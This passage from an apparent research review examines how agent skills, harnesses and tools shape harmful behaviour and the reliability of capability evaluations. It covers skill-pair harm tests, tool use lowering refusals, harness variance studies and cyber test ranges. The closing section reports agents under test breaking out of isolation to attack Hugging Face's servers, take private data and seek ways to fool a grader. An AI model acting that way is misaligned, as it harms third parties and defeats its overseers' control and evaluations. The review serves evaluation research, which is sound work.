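| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.7% | 1.3% | 4.1% |
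| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| Average | 1.4% | 33.6% | 35.9% |

The near-zero rates for single skills are largely a result of the design. A skill that only looks things up cannot change anything, and the definition of harm requires a target that the finding skill has identified. On a strict reading of that definition, the acting skill alone should have scored exactly zero. The contrast between one skill and two therefore mainly confirms that the cases work as intended, providing a route to harm only when both skills are present.

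The rates with both skills are more informative because they show how often each model took the route when it was available. For DeepSeek V4, the finding skill had no effect alone but raised the rate by 90 points when the acting skill was also present. No change of measurement scale would remove that interaction. The same pairs made the same routes available to the two Claude models but had almost no effect on the outcome.

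Because Xie and colleagues wrote their skills to fit together, their rates don't show how often ordinary skills would fit together. In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used unmodified public skills with harmless task descriptions and recorded harmful outcomes for 17.0% of pairs with complementary functions, compared with 3.1% of random pairs. Both groups were tested with the same kind of prompt, so this is evidence that which skills are paired matters when the request doesn't already ask for the harm.

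### Why the two results are compatible

The two experiments differ in what they asked the models to do, what the skills contributed and what counted as harm.

| | Control by Wang and colleagues | Capability-flow test by Xie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Names the harmful goal | Describes an ordinary task, or spells out the steps |
| What the skills contribute | Nothing that the reply requires | A target, and the means to act on it |
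| What counts as harm | A written reply that complies | A recorded change to the target |
| Rate without the pair | 94% | 0% |
| Rate with the pair | 61% | 0% to 92.5%, depending on the model |

Of the three conditions for harm, only the models' disposition could vary in Wang and colleagues' control, because the route was open throughout. In the capability-flow test, there was no route until both skills were present, and disposition then helped determine how many runs ended in harm. A pair of skills can therefore be necessary for harm even if it makes no model more willing to cause it.

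The two studies' results are also fairly consistent for the models they both tested. The DeepSeek V4 models complied in every trial of the direct request, and DeepSeek V4 caused harm most often in the capability-flow test. GLM 5.1 complied with the direct request in three of nine trials and caused harm in about a quarter of the capability-flow runs. The comparison is loose because Xie and colleagues don't specify which version of DeepSeek V4 they used, and because agreeing to an openly harmful request is different from causing harm during an ordinary task.

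### What the experiments can say about planning

Neither study measured planning. Wang and colleagues stated the goal and required at most two steps, and Xie and colleagues required the agent to find something and then act on it. Almost any model that can run an agent can put two steps in order.

The prompt that spelled out the steps comes closest to a test of planning, because it supplied the plan, as Sinha and colleagues did in their word-counting task. A model that had failed only because it didn't see how the skills fitted together should have caused the harm much more often with this prompt. But the average rate of harm rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the exception, with a rise of 11.9 points, so it may have failed at the ordinary task some of the time because it didn't work out the steps.

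For the other models, the small difference suggests that working out the steps was not the main obstacle. Claude Opus 4.5 caused harm in 0.7% of runs even when it was given the steps, which a lack of planning ability can hardly explain. However, spelling out the steps also makes the aim more obvious. A model might therefore find the task easier but refuse more often, and these effects could cancel out and leave a small difference. The published rates count only completed harm and do not separate refusals from mistakes.

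Longer chains might require more planning, but an agent can assemble a chain and then stop before the harmful step. *CompoSkill* (2026) reports that agents given three-skill combinations assembled the risky chain more often than they completed the harmful step, and that GPT-5.4 assembled fewer chains than other models.

These results do not refute the limit claim. DeepSeek V4's 91.5% would exceed a ceiling based on tests of one skill at a time, but a defender of the claim could say that a sensible planning test would have shown that the model can link two steps, and that the ceiling would have allowed for it. To test the claim, researchers would need models with known planning scores, routes of different lengths, and separate counts of refusals, mistakes and failures to find the route.

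The results are stronger evidence against a safety process that reviews skills separately. In the capability-flow test, such a review would have found almost no harm from any skill with any model.

### Skills and tools that change a model's willingness

Wang and colleagues conclude that the skills determine what is reachable and the model determines what happens. This suggests that an agent's disposition depends on the model alone, but other experiments show that it also depends on what the agent has available.

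Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, gave harmful requests to eight open-weight models. In ordinary conversation without tools, Llama 3.1 8B refused 94.1% of the requests. When the prompt listed tools that could carry out the requests but included an instruction to reply in text, the model refused 55.1%. When the instruction was to use the tools, it refused 9.6%. Refusal rates fell at both steps in all eight models, though often by much less than in Llama. Gemma 4 12B's rate fell from 93.5% to 87.1% and then to 78.0%.

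A system prompt that encouraged tool use without listing any tools had little consistent effect, so most of the change came from the presence of the tools and the instruction to use them. Rodríguez and colleagues used a language model to score conversations and checked for the relevant calls to score tool use, so the direction of each drop is more certain than its exact size. They also found that the models' internal activity still clearly distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when tools were present. The models apparently still detected the harm, but it took a stronger signal to trigger a refusal.

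In Wang and colleagues' control, by contrast, models complied less when skills were added. The skills were only text in the prompt and the models could not call any tools, so the result may not hold for agents that can.

A skill's output can also change what an agent will do. In another of Xie and colleagues' tests, an agent received a request to install a harmful skill from a simulated marketplace. In half the trials, a review skill had first produced a favourable assessment. The agent could install the harmful skill in either case, so the assessment did not make any new action possible. Across five models, with 401 trials per model in each condition, the assessment raised the average installation rate from 1.1% to 83.9%.

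The agents may have believed the assessment without becoming any more willing to cause harm, much as the agent in the GitLab case followed instructions in a public issue. The effect varied widely across models. With an endorsement, Claude Opus 4.5 installed the harmful skill in all 401 trials, while Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 25.2% of trials. Yet Opus 4.5 never caused the harm in the capability-flow test, where both skills were present for an ordinary task. A low rate in one test of disposition therefore doesn't guarantee a low rate in another, even for the same model.

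Xie and colleagues also tested whether earlier material in a session makes agents more likely to approve risky requests. Across ten models and 118 cases, agents approved an average of 15.7% of requests after unrelated material, 27.0% after an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% after an advisory skill gave a favourable assessment but no formal permission.

This is weaker evidence about combining skills, because the increase from 15.7% to 27.0% occurred without any link between skills. In the 52 cases that met a stricter standard, approval occurred in 35.1% of runs with a related task description, 18.4% with an advisory skill that reported only plain findings, and 39.6% with one that gave a stronger assessment. Much of the effect seems to come from relevant-sounding context, whether or not a skill supplies it.

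### Whether stronger models cause more harm

The results don't show harm increasing as models improve, which one might expect if the risk reduced to planning capability. In Wang and colleagues' Claude trials, the smaller Haiku 4.5 complied where the larger Sonnet 4.6 refused. Among the Qwen models, the lightweight Qwen3.6 Flash complied in eight of nine trials, and the more powerful Qwen3.7 Max complied in one.

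Harm doesn't reliably fall as models improve either. In the capability-flow test, GPT-5.5 caused harm about eleven times as often as GPT-5.4. SkillsBench includes pass rates without skills for four of the models in that test and for two versions of a fifth, DeepSeek V4, whose scores are almost identical. Of these five, the two with the lowest pass rates, MiniMax M2.7 and DeepSeek V4, caused harm most often, but GPT-5.5, which had the highest pass rate, came third.

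Which of two models makes forbidden tool calls more often can depend on how the request is presented. In an earlier set of trials, Wang and colleagues described the skills' capabilities in the abstract instead of supplying the skill files. Sonnet 4.6 made forbidden tool calls in 10 of 27 trials and Haiku 4.5 in 4. With real skill files and a direct request to download and run a program, Haiku made them in all 39 trials and Sonnet in none of nine. The two sets are not directly comparable, because the earlier trials covered three kinds of harm and three ways of asking. Haiku made no forbidden calls in 24 trials with shorter skill files and other kinds of harm.

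These reversals don't refute the ranking claim, which excludes refusals. But they mean that an evaluator cannot infer a model's planning capability from how often it causes harm, or infer how often it causes harm from its planning capability. A low rate of harm that results from refusals also doesn't set an upper limit on capability, because refusals can be fragile. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that models refused both with and without tools and searched automatically for text that would overcome the refusal. The search succeeded more often, and in fewer steps, when the models had tools.

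## Statistical studies that separate model from harness

One agent may outscore another because of its model, its harness or a good match between the two. Several research groups have tried to separate these effects by running the same models in several harnesses on the same tasks and calculating how much of the variation in scores is associated with each. If nearly all of it were associated with the model, evaluators could learn most of what they need to know by testing the model alone. The published results seem to conflict. Some studies attribute under 1% of the variation to the harness, while in another, changing the harness moved one model's score by over 40 percentage points.

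### How variance decomposition works

The variance of a set of scores is their average squared distance from the mean. Variance decomposition divides it into parts associated with the model, the harness and their interaction. This table gives invented success rates for two models in two harnesses.

| | Harness X | Harness Y | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 50% |
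| Harness's average | 55% | 55% | 55% |

Model A averages 5 points above the overall mean of 55%, and model B averages 5 points below it. Both harnesses average 55%, so neither is better in general. If the effects of model and harness simply added up, model A would score 60% in both harnesses. It actually scores 70% in harness X, and the extra 10 points are the interaction:

interaction = score − model's average − harness's average + overall average = 70 − 60 − 55 + 55 = 10

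*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to the share of runs that end normally with a result an evaluator can score.

The four scores lie 15, 5, 15 and 5 points from the mean, so the variance is (225 + 25 + 225 + 25) / 4, or 125. The model accounts for 5² = 25 of this, or 20%, and the interaction between model and harness accounts for 10² = 100, or 80%. The harness accounts for none of it, even though changing the harness changes each model's score by 20 points and reverses their order. The harness share reflects only the average difference between harnesses, so it can be zero even when the choice of harness has a large effect.

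In real studies, results also depend on the task and on chance. Some tasks are harder for every agent, some suit a particular model or harness, and an agent may pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *MedicalHarness* (2026) separates this variation between repeated runs from the effects of model, harness and interaction. In a study that runs each combination of model and harness only once per task, the unexplained share of the variation mixes chance with effects specific to one combination of task, model and harness.

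The result also depends on what counts as part of the harness. *MedicalHarness* keeps the tasks, the model version and the deadline the same, but each harness has its own prompts, tool formats and retry rules.

### How reliably leaderboards rank models

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agent leaderboards support conclusions about models or only about whole agents. It uses generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. An agent's score depends on the model, the tasks and the harness, much as a pupil's mark in an oral exam depends on the pupil, the questions and the examiner.

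The purpose of the ranking determines what counts as error. Someone choosing an agent to deploy wants to know whether its model and harness work well together. But for someone ranking models, an unusually good match counts as error, because the model might lose its advantage in another harness.

The analysis covers 22 benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project at Princeton University, and contain 29,923 runs with 54 models, 13 harnesses and 1,117 tasks. The other 13 come from Harbor Index, a smaller collection used as a check. Hardy and colleagues count the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two models.

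For each of the nine benchmarks, they model the log-odds that a run succeeds as a sum of seven terms: an overall level, the task, the model, the harness, and the three possible pairings of task, model and harness. They then estimate how much each term varies. The reliability of a ranking of models is

reliability = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₜₘ/*t* + *V*ₘₕ/*h* + *V*ᵣ/(*t* × *h*))

- *V*ₘ is the variance of the lasting differences between models.
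- *V*ₜₘ is the variance that comes from particular tasks suiting particular models.
- *V*ₘₕ is the variance that comes from particular harnesses suiting particular models.
- *V*ᵣ is the leftover variance of a single run, which on this scale is π²/3, or about 3.29.
- *t* is the number of tasks and *h* is the number of harnesses.

A reliability of 1 means the observed scores perfectly match the models' averages over all tasks and harnesses of the same kinds, and 0 means the two are unrelated. The formula omits the general difficulty of a task and the general quality of a harness because they affect every model equally.

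Suppose *V*ₘ is 1.0, *V*ₜₘ is 1.0, *V*ₘₕ is 0.5 and *V*ᵣ is 3.29. With 100 tasks and 2 harnesses, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.016), or about 0.78. The table gives the results for other designs.

| Tasks | Harnesses | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 8 | 0.93 |

With two harnesses, almost all the error is the 0.25 that comes from how well particular models suit particular harnesses. Testing more harnesses can reduce that error, but testing more tasks cannot.

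The same runs can rank fixed pairs of model and harness much more reliably, because the differences between harnesses and the quality of each match are then part of what the test measures. If the harnesses have a variance of 0.5 and the fit between particular tasks and particular harnesses has a variance of 1.0, the reliability with 100 tasks is 2 / (2 + 5.29/100), or about 0.97.

Real leaderboards show the same contrast. These are the ranges that Hardy and colleagues estimate for the nine benchmarks from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

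| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability for ranking fixed pairs of model and harness | 0.935 | 0.994 |
| Reliability for ranking the underlying models | 0.148 | 0.841 |
| Agreement between two harnesses on the ranking of models | 0.151 | 0.852 |

Adding tasks would hardly help. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability for ranking models by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, where agents carry out tasks on live websites, reliability would rise only from 0.148 to 0.153.

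In an analysis of all nine benchmarks together, the lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of 0.78 in log-odds, which is enough to raise a success rate from 50% to 69%. The effect of how well a model and harness match has a standard deviation of 0.36 across benchmarks, with a further 0.55 specific to each benchmark. Within a single benchmark, these two combine to about 0.66 (a calculation that is not in the paper), so a well-suited harness can matter almost as much as a better model.

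These estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three harnesses, and 11 of the 13 harnesses appear on only one benchmark. The lowest figure for agreement between harnesses, 0.151, has a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. Reliability also depends on which models are tested, because no benchmark can reliably rank models that are all about equally good.

These data also give some support to the prediction claim. Spreading the same total number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability for ranking models from about 0.44 to 0.75. The resulting estimates of the models' lasting differences also agreed better with rankings on four outside benchmarks than simple average scores did, with an average rank correlation of 0.79 compared with 0.46. However, the outside comparisons involved only 6 to 20 models each, and the intervals for the improvement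 on each benchmark include zero. Something about a model still seems to carry over from one agent to another, but these data cannot show how much of it is planning.

Setting a ceiling on risk requires reliable success rates as well as a reliable ranking. Hardy and colleagues found that scores were substantially less reliable than rankings on all nine benchmarks.

### Studies that find small harness effects

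*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on 642 programming tasks, with one counted attempt per combination. The table shows the share of tasks each model solved.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The task accounted for 31.7% of the variance in whether a run succeeded, the model for 2.65%, the harness for 0.29% and the interaction for 0.36%. None of these explained the remaining 65.0%.

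Some of the differences behind these small shares are sizeable. Averaged over the three harnesses, Kimi K3 solved 97.1% of tasks and Inkling solved 88.5%. This gap of almost nine points contributes so little because the total includes all the variation among individual passes and failures. Inkling also scored 7.5 points lower in Pi than in OpenCode, with a 95% interval of 4.7 to 10.2 points. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

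The other two models scored close to the maximum, so a better harness could not have helped them much. The harness could make a much larger difference on a harmful task that models rarely complete.

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, collected over 25,000 runs in eight scientific fields. They used three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, in two harnesses with standardised tools. They estimated each model's abilities from separate questions on the knowledge and reasoning that each field requires, then used a statistical model to predict success from these abilities, the task and the harness. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, the field and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the harness for 1.5%.

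Of the studies in this group, this one comes closest to testing the prediction claim, because it measures an ability separately and then uses it to predict how well the agent does. The result supports the claim for a fixed set of tools. But the study covered only three models, and each had a different reasoning score for each field, so it does not show that one general planning score would predict as well. The two harnesses were also similar, both simple loops in which the model called a tool, read the result and continued.

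In another experiment, Ríos-García and colleagues put steps from an earlier successful run into the model's context. In a field where tasks follow a known procedure, such as predicting properties with machine learning, one or two steps were enough to raise the success rate. In fields where the agent had to form and test hypotheses, only an almost complete run helped. The contents of an agent's context can therefore affect its success, even if the choice between two simple harnesses hardly does.

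*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) studied disposition rather than capability. Six models answered questions from four safety benchmarks, both directly and in three harnesses, for a total of 60,112 scored responses. The benchmark explained 15.1% of the variance and the harness 0.5%. Two of the harnesses each lowered the average safety score by 0.8 points. The third, map-reduce, splits a question among several calls to the model and then combines the answers. It lowered the average score by 7.3 points.

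Map-reduce often removed the answer options from multiple-choice questions when it split them. To measure the effect of format, Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. Without answer options, scores were 4.8 points higher on social bias and 19.6 points higher on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores were 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test. These gaps partly reflect scoring, since a program extracted the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones. A harness that changes the format can therefore raise scores on one benchmark and lower them on another.

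The effect also varied between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. The average change for these two models was only 1 point. Gringras estimates the reliability of a single combined safety score at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0.000 to 0.879, and concludes that such a score should not be used to decide whether to deploy a model.

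### Studies in which model and harness are entangled

CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published papers using the papers' code and data. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) corrected the benchmark and ran three models, each in three harnesses, on its 39 tasks.

| Model | Developer's own harness | OpenCode | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
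| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 84.6% | 51.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.3% | 82.1% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.7% | 82.1% | 82.1% |

Some of these comparisons also involve different reasoning settings, but GPT-5.4 scored 43.6 points lower in CORE-Agent than in its developer's harness with the same setting. Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, so CORE-Agent was not simply a poor harness.

The harness affected how the models tried to solve the tasks. GPT-5.4 read answers from images of figures in 1% of runs in its developer's harness and 56% of runs in CORE-Agent. This usually worked when the paper's code had run cleanly, but failed about half the time when the agent had given up on the code. Choosing whether to repair the code or read an image instead is a planning decision, so a planning score from one harness may not predict well how the same model plans in another.

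Agents with the same average score can also have different abilities. Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% in both OpenCode and CORE-Agent, but the two agents had different outcomes on 12 of the 39 tasks. Both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would score 100% if the best harness for each task were chosen after seeing the results. Part of this gain is luck, since extra attempts would help even in the same harness. Nadgir and colleagues conclude that the effects of model and harness are "not cleanly separable".

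*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested three models in four harnesses on τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers. Changing only the harness moved one model's score by up to 0.267 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one harness and came last in another. The harness accounted for 2.9% of the variance and the model for 0.8%. This is weak evidence, because each combination had only 15 tasks, so a difference of 0.267 is four tasks. None of the differences was statistically significant.

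Their experiment with another benchmark, ComtradeBench, shows more clearly how a harness can hide differences between models. An agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the rest. The original harness retries failed requests, removes the duplicates and submits the records by itself. On one task, seven models using this harness submitted identical data and received perfect scores. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still had perfect scores, GPT-4o scored 0.4, and GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B scored zero.

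Like the published attack script, the original harness handled enough of the task for weak models to succeed as often as strong ones. An evaluator who treated Llama's score of zero as its ceiling would have been wrong. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues attribute the zeros mainly to failures in preparing and submitting the records, so the harness mostly made up for poor execution rather than poor planning.

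*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed comparison of current models, tests five models in four harnesses on three benchmarks. The table shows the results for 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 57.1% | 34.9% | 30.2% | 41.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 49.2% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 54.0% |
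| GLM-5.3 | 41.3% | 42.9% | 31.7% | 41.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.1% | 17.5% | 11.1% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.2% | 9.5% | 6.3% | 7.9% |

Claude leads GPT by 7.9 points in OpenHands and trails it by 30.2 points in Pi. If this reversal is real, the ranking claim fails in at least one of the two harnesses, because whichever model plans better trails in one of them. This conclusion doesn't require measuring planning.

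However, Claude's lead in OpenHands is only five tasks and could be chance. If we treat the runs as independent, the 95% interval for the lead is 7.9 ± 17.4 points, and the interval for Claude's deficit in Pi is 30.2 ± 16.6 points. (These intervals are not in the paper.) The deficit in Pi is clear, and so is the change in the gap between harnesses.

The run records suggest that the differences often came from execution. OpenHands stops a run after repeated identical failures. This ended 55 runs across the three benchmarks, and in 48 of them Kimi K3 had kept issuing an edit command without the text to insert. On one task, Kimi finished its design but repeated the same faulty command four times, so OpenHands stopped it before it had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. Pi sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs got stuck on a final command that never finished.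 GPT usually avoided this by setting its own limits.

For four of the five models, the best harness also changed from one benchmark to another, while Kimi did best in openJiuwen on all three. Similarly, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues found in 52,168 runs on six benchmarks that a pair of model and harness could finish its runs unusually reliably on one benchmark and unusually unreliably on another. An evaluator may therefore be unable to tell from ordinary tasks which harness would suit a model for an attack.

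### Why small shares and large effects are compatible

The studies divide up different totals, so a large share in one can correspond to a small share in another.

| Study | What the shares divide | Model | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dan and colleagues | Success or failure of single runs | 2.65% | 0.29% |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | The part of success that a statistical model explains | 41.4% (reasoning ability) | 1.5% |
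| Gringras | Safety scores of single responses | – | 0.5% |
| Zhang, Motaali and colleagues | Scores on τ-bench tasks | 0.8% | 2.9% |

The shares of variance attributed to the model and the harness also depend on which models and harnesses the researchers chose. Among the table's 20 average scores on Terminal-Bench 4, the model accounts for 88% of the variance, the harness for 2%, and a mixture of interaction and chance for the other 10%. Without Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, those shares become 48%, 11% and 41%. (These calculations are not in the paper.) The harnesses had the same effects on the remaining three models in both calculations. The model's share is larger in the first because including two much weaker models increases the differences between models.

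The harness share also depends on which harnesses are compared. It will usually be small for two simple loops with the same tools, but might be large if one of those loops is compared with the original ComtradeBench harness.

Even if a share of variance is correct for a whole population of agents, it may not describe the risk. Suppose that ten models run in ten harnesses, and that each of the 100 pairs succeeds at an attack 10% of the time, except for one pair that succeeds 90% of the time. The model and the harness each account for only about 0.6% of the variance in outcomes, and their interaction accounts for about 5%. The model in the exceptional pair succeeds 18% of the time on average across the ten harnesses, but an attacker who finds the right harness for it can use that harness every time and succeed in 90% of attempts.

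An average describes what to expect from a harness picked at random, which is useful for comparing models. A small harness share also makes an agent's typical performance easier to predict. But a safety ceiling has to hold for the best combination an attacker could find, which variance shares do not describe.

Strong models can also depend on the harness, so testing them in only one may not be enough. Claude Opus 5 scored 27 points lower in Pi than in OpenHands on Terminal-Bench 4. The results for Inkling fit the idea that only weak models depend on the harness, but DeepSeek V4 Pro, by far the weakest model overall, varied by only about 6 points because it solved few tasks in any harness.

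### Changing the harness and adding skills

Most of these studies tried to keep the agents' powers the same while changing the harness. Ríos-García and colleagues standardised the tools, and Li, Zhou and colleagues added no skills beyond the harnesses' defaults. Some built-in tools still differed. In the study by Dan and colleagues, mini-swe-agent provided only a shell, while Pi and OpenCode also had tools for reading, searching and editing files. A shell can do all of that, so the extra tools probably didn't let the agents do anything new.

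A new skill can make a new approach possible or supply a procedure the agent lacked, so a small harness effect in an experiment without such skills is weak evidence of what would happen if someone added them. The harness may also matter more once skills are available, as it did for Claude Opus 4.7 in SkillsBench.

Researchers could extend generalizability theory to skills by treating the toolset as another condition, like the task or the harness. The reliability formula would then include the variance from particular toolsets suiting particular models, divided by the number of toolsets tested. Testing enough toolsets could make the ranking of models very reliable for similar toolsets. But a skill written for one particular attack may be unlike anything in the sample, so even a very reliable ranking could not rule out a large gain from it.

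## Evidence from cyber test ranges and real incidents

In simulated cyberattacks, researchers have changed either the model or the tools while keeping the other the same, and both changes have made a large difference. Real incidents are harder to learn from, because nobody can rerun them with another model or without one of the tools.

### Changing the model on the same network

The Last Ones is a simulated company network that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses to test models on a multi-step cyberattack. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and would take a human about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026). The network has no active defenders, and the agent is not penalized for triggering an alarm.

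*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes a simple harness that runs a standard loop of reasoning and tool calls, with the security-testing tools of the Kali Linux operating system and some other cyber tools. An attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, and the harness condenses earlier material so that long attempts can continue.

The table combines the April results with those in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026.

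| Model | Attempts that finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, May | 6 of 10 | – |

The newer version of Mythos Preview also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before. The rise from three to six completions on The Last Ones is weaker evidence of improvement, because a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 37% of the time, according to an exact test that is not in AISI's reports.

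These results fit the view that the model determines the risk, but they don't show that planning improved, because AISI describes the ranges as tests of both planning and execution. With 32 independent steps and no retries, as in the earlier word-counting calculations, raising accuracy per step from 96.3% to 98.4% would double the completion rate from 30% to 60%, even without better planning.

AISI also found that models kept making progress as their token budgets grew, and it expects Mythos Preview to improve further beyond 100 million tokens. In a separate set of shorter tests, limited to 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt. Without the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt as well. A ceiling based on such tests would apply only at the budget tested, and anyone running the model can increase that budget. AISI says its simple harness also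 understates what models could do with a better one.

### Changing the tools for the same model

In *Incalmo*, Singer, Lucas and colleagues (2025) tested a layer of software that sits between a model and the network it is attacking. The model writes its plan using five high-level tasks: scanning a network, moving to another computer, gaining higher privileges, searching for information and copying data out. Ordinary programs then carry out the tasks. Incalmo also records what the agent has discovered and can suggest routes to a target.

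The experiment used 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers, with known vulnerabilities and no defenders. Claude Sonnet 4 attacked each network five times with Incalmo and five times with a command line and an expert-designed prompt, the best of the earlier systems tested. Each attempt had a 75-minute limit.

| Result for Claude Sonnet 4 | With Incalmo | With a command line |
|---|---|---|
| Networks where it obtained a target at least once | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
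| Networks where it obtained a target in all five attempts | 28 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Networks where it obtained every target | 9 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Singer and colleagues also compared smaller and larger models on ten of the networks. The smaller models with Incalmo succeeded on nine, and the larger models with the command line succeeded on two. In a network based on the 2017 breach of the credit agency Equifax, the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 copied the data from every database with Incalmo, while Sonnet 4 copied a single file with the command line.

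This is evidence against the limit claim, because a ceiling based on what the smaller models could do with a command line would have been much too low. It doesn't refute the ranking claim, which compares models that have the same toolset. The ten models tested with Incalmo differed little, each succeeding on between six and nine of the ten networks. However, one success in five attempts was enough to count, so this measure could hide large differences in reliability.

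### How much of the planning Incalmo does

Without Incalmo, the models planned badly and made mistakes in execution. Between 47% and 90% of their commands were irrelevant to the attack, and the models often got the relevant ones wrong. Incalmo helps with both problems because its programs carry out the tasks reliably and make some of the decisions, such as which route to use for copying data out.

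Singer and colleagues removed parts of Incalmo to see which mattered. When they replaced its five high-level tasks with 19 low-level ones, none of the ten models succeeded on any of the ten networks, even though the models could still ask for suggested routes. When they kept the high-level tasks but removed access to the records and suggestions, models succeeded on one to five fewer networks.

The high-level tasks were therefore essential, but this doesn't show whether they mainly replaced planning or execution. A high-level task replaces several low-level ones, so the model has fewer commands to get right and a much shorter plan to work out.

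In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 3.5 chose the high-level tasks and carried them out itself, in place of Incalmo's programs. It failed on all three networks tested, but succeeded on all three when it took over only the task of moving between computers. This suggests the model could plan the attack and perform at least one difficult part of it, but could not perform every part reliably enough.

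Tools also need something to direct them. Caldera, an attack system with over 1,000 possible actions and no language model, failed on all ten networks. A better test of how much the model contributes would be to have a simple search program choose among Incalmo's five tasks. If the program did as well as the models, the models' planning would add little.

Some of the remaining failures look like planning failures. On the three networks where Sonnet 4 failed with Incalmo, it did not seem to account for the fact that scanning from a different place could reveal different computers. In other cases, the model stopped after obtaining one target when it could have used Incalmo to find routes to others.

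The size of the benefit may also be specific to these networks. Anthropic, which took part in the research, acknowledges that some of Incalmo's tools were built with the test scenarios in mind and that attacks on real networks would require new tools.

### Newer models without Incalmo

Anthropic later repeated the Equifax test with newer models. Without Incalmo, Claude Sonnet 3.5 stopped before finding the computers it was supposed to attack. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed the attack in two of five attempts using only a command line and standard tools. *AIs are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Internet Vulnerabilities* (Schneier on Security, January 2026) drew attention to the result.

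Anthropic concludes that the older model could already reason about strategy when Incalmo handled the details, but lacked technical knowledge and could not solve problems by itself. Sonnet 4.5 recognised a known vulnerability and wrote the code to exploit it, both tasks that Incalmo had previously done for the model. A tool can therefore become less useful as models become able to do the same work.

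In the newer tests, Sonnet 4.5 still could not make meaningful progress on five of the nine networks without Incalmo. Even on the Equifax network, the newer model without Incalmo copied data from only a few databases in the published example, while the older model with Incalmo copied data from all 48.

*Cochise* (2026) reports that security testing researchers have gradually replaced complex harnesses with simpler ones and stronger models, although layers like Incalmo still help smaller models. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026) compared versions of one system with 30 and 115 tools and found that performance did not rise in proportion to the number of tools. A larger toolset could even lead the model to neglect important tools. But when a system lacked suitable specialised tools, it performed only as well as the model could with basic ones.

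*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) found that both the model and the harness mattered. One harness's performance differed significantly between two sets of models, which the study attributes to how much the models knew about cybersecurity. Results also differed between harnesses that all used GPT-5.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their cyber abilities. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must use a particular software flaw to obtain a secret string. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access.

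OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August, give detailed accounts of the attack on Hugging Face. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and two of its staff members wrote its report with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data.

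Many of the agents could already work out the secret string without using the intended flaw. They expected an automated grader to check their method too, and hoped to learn from data on Hugging Face how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

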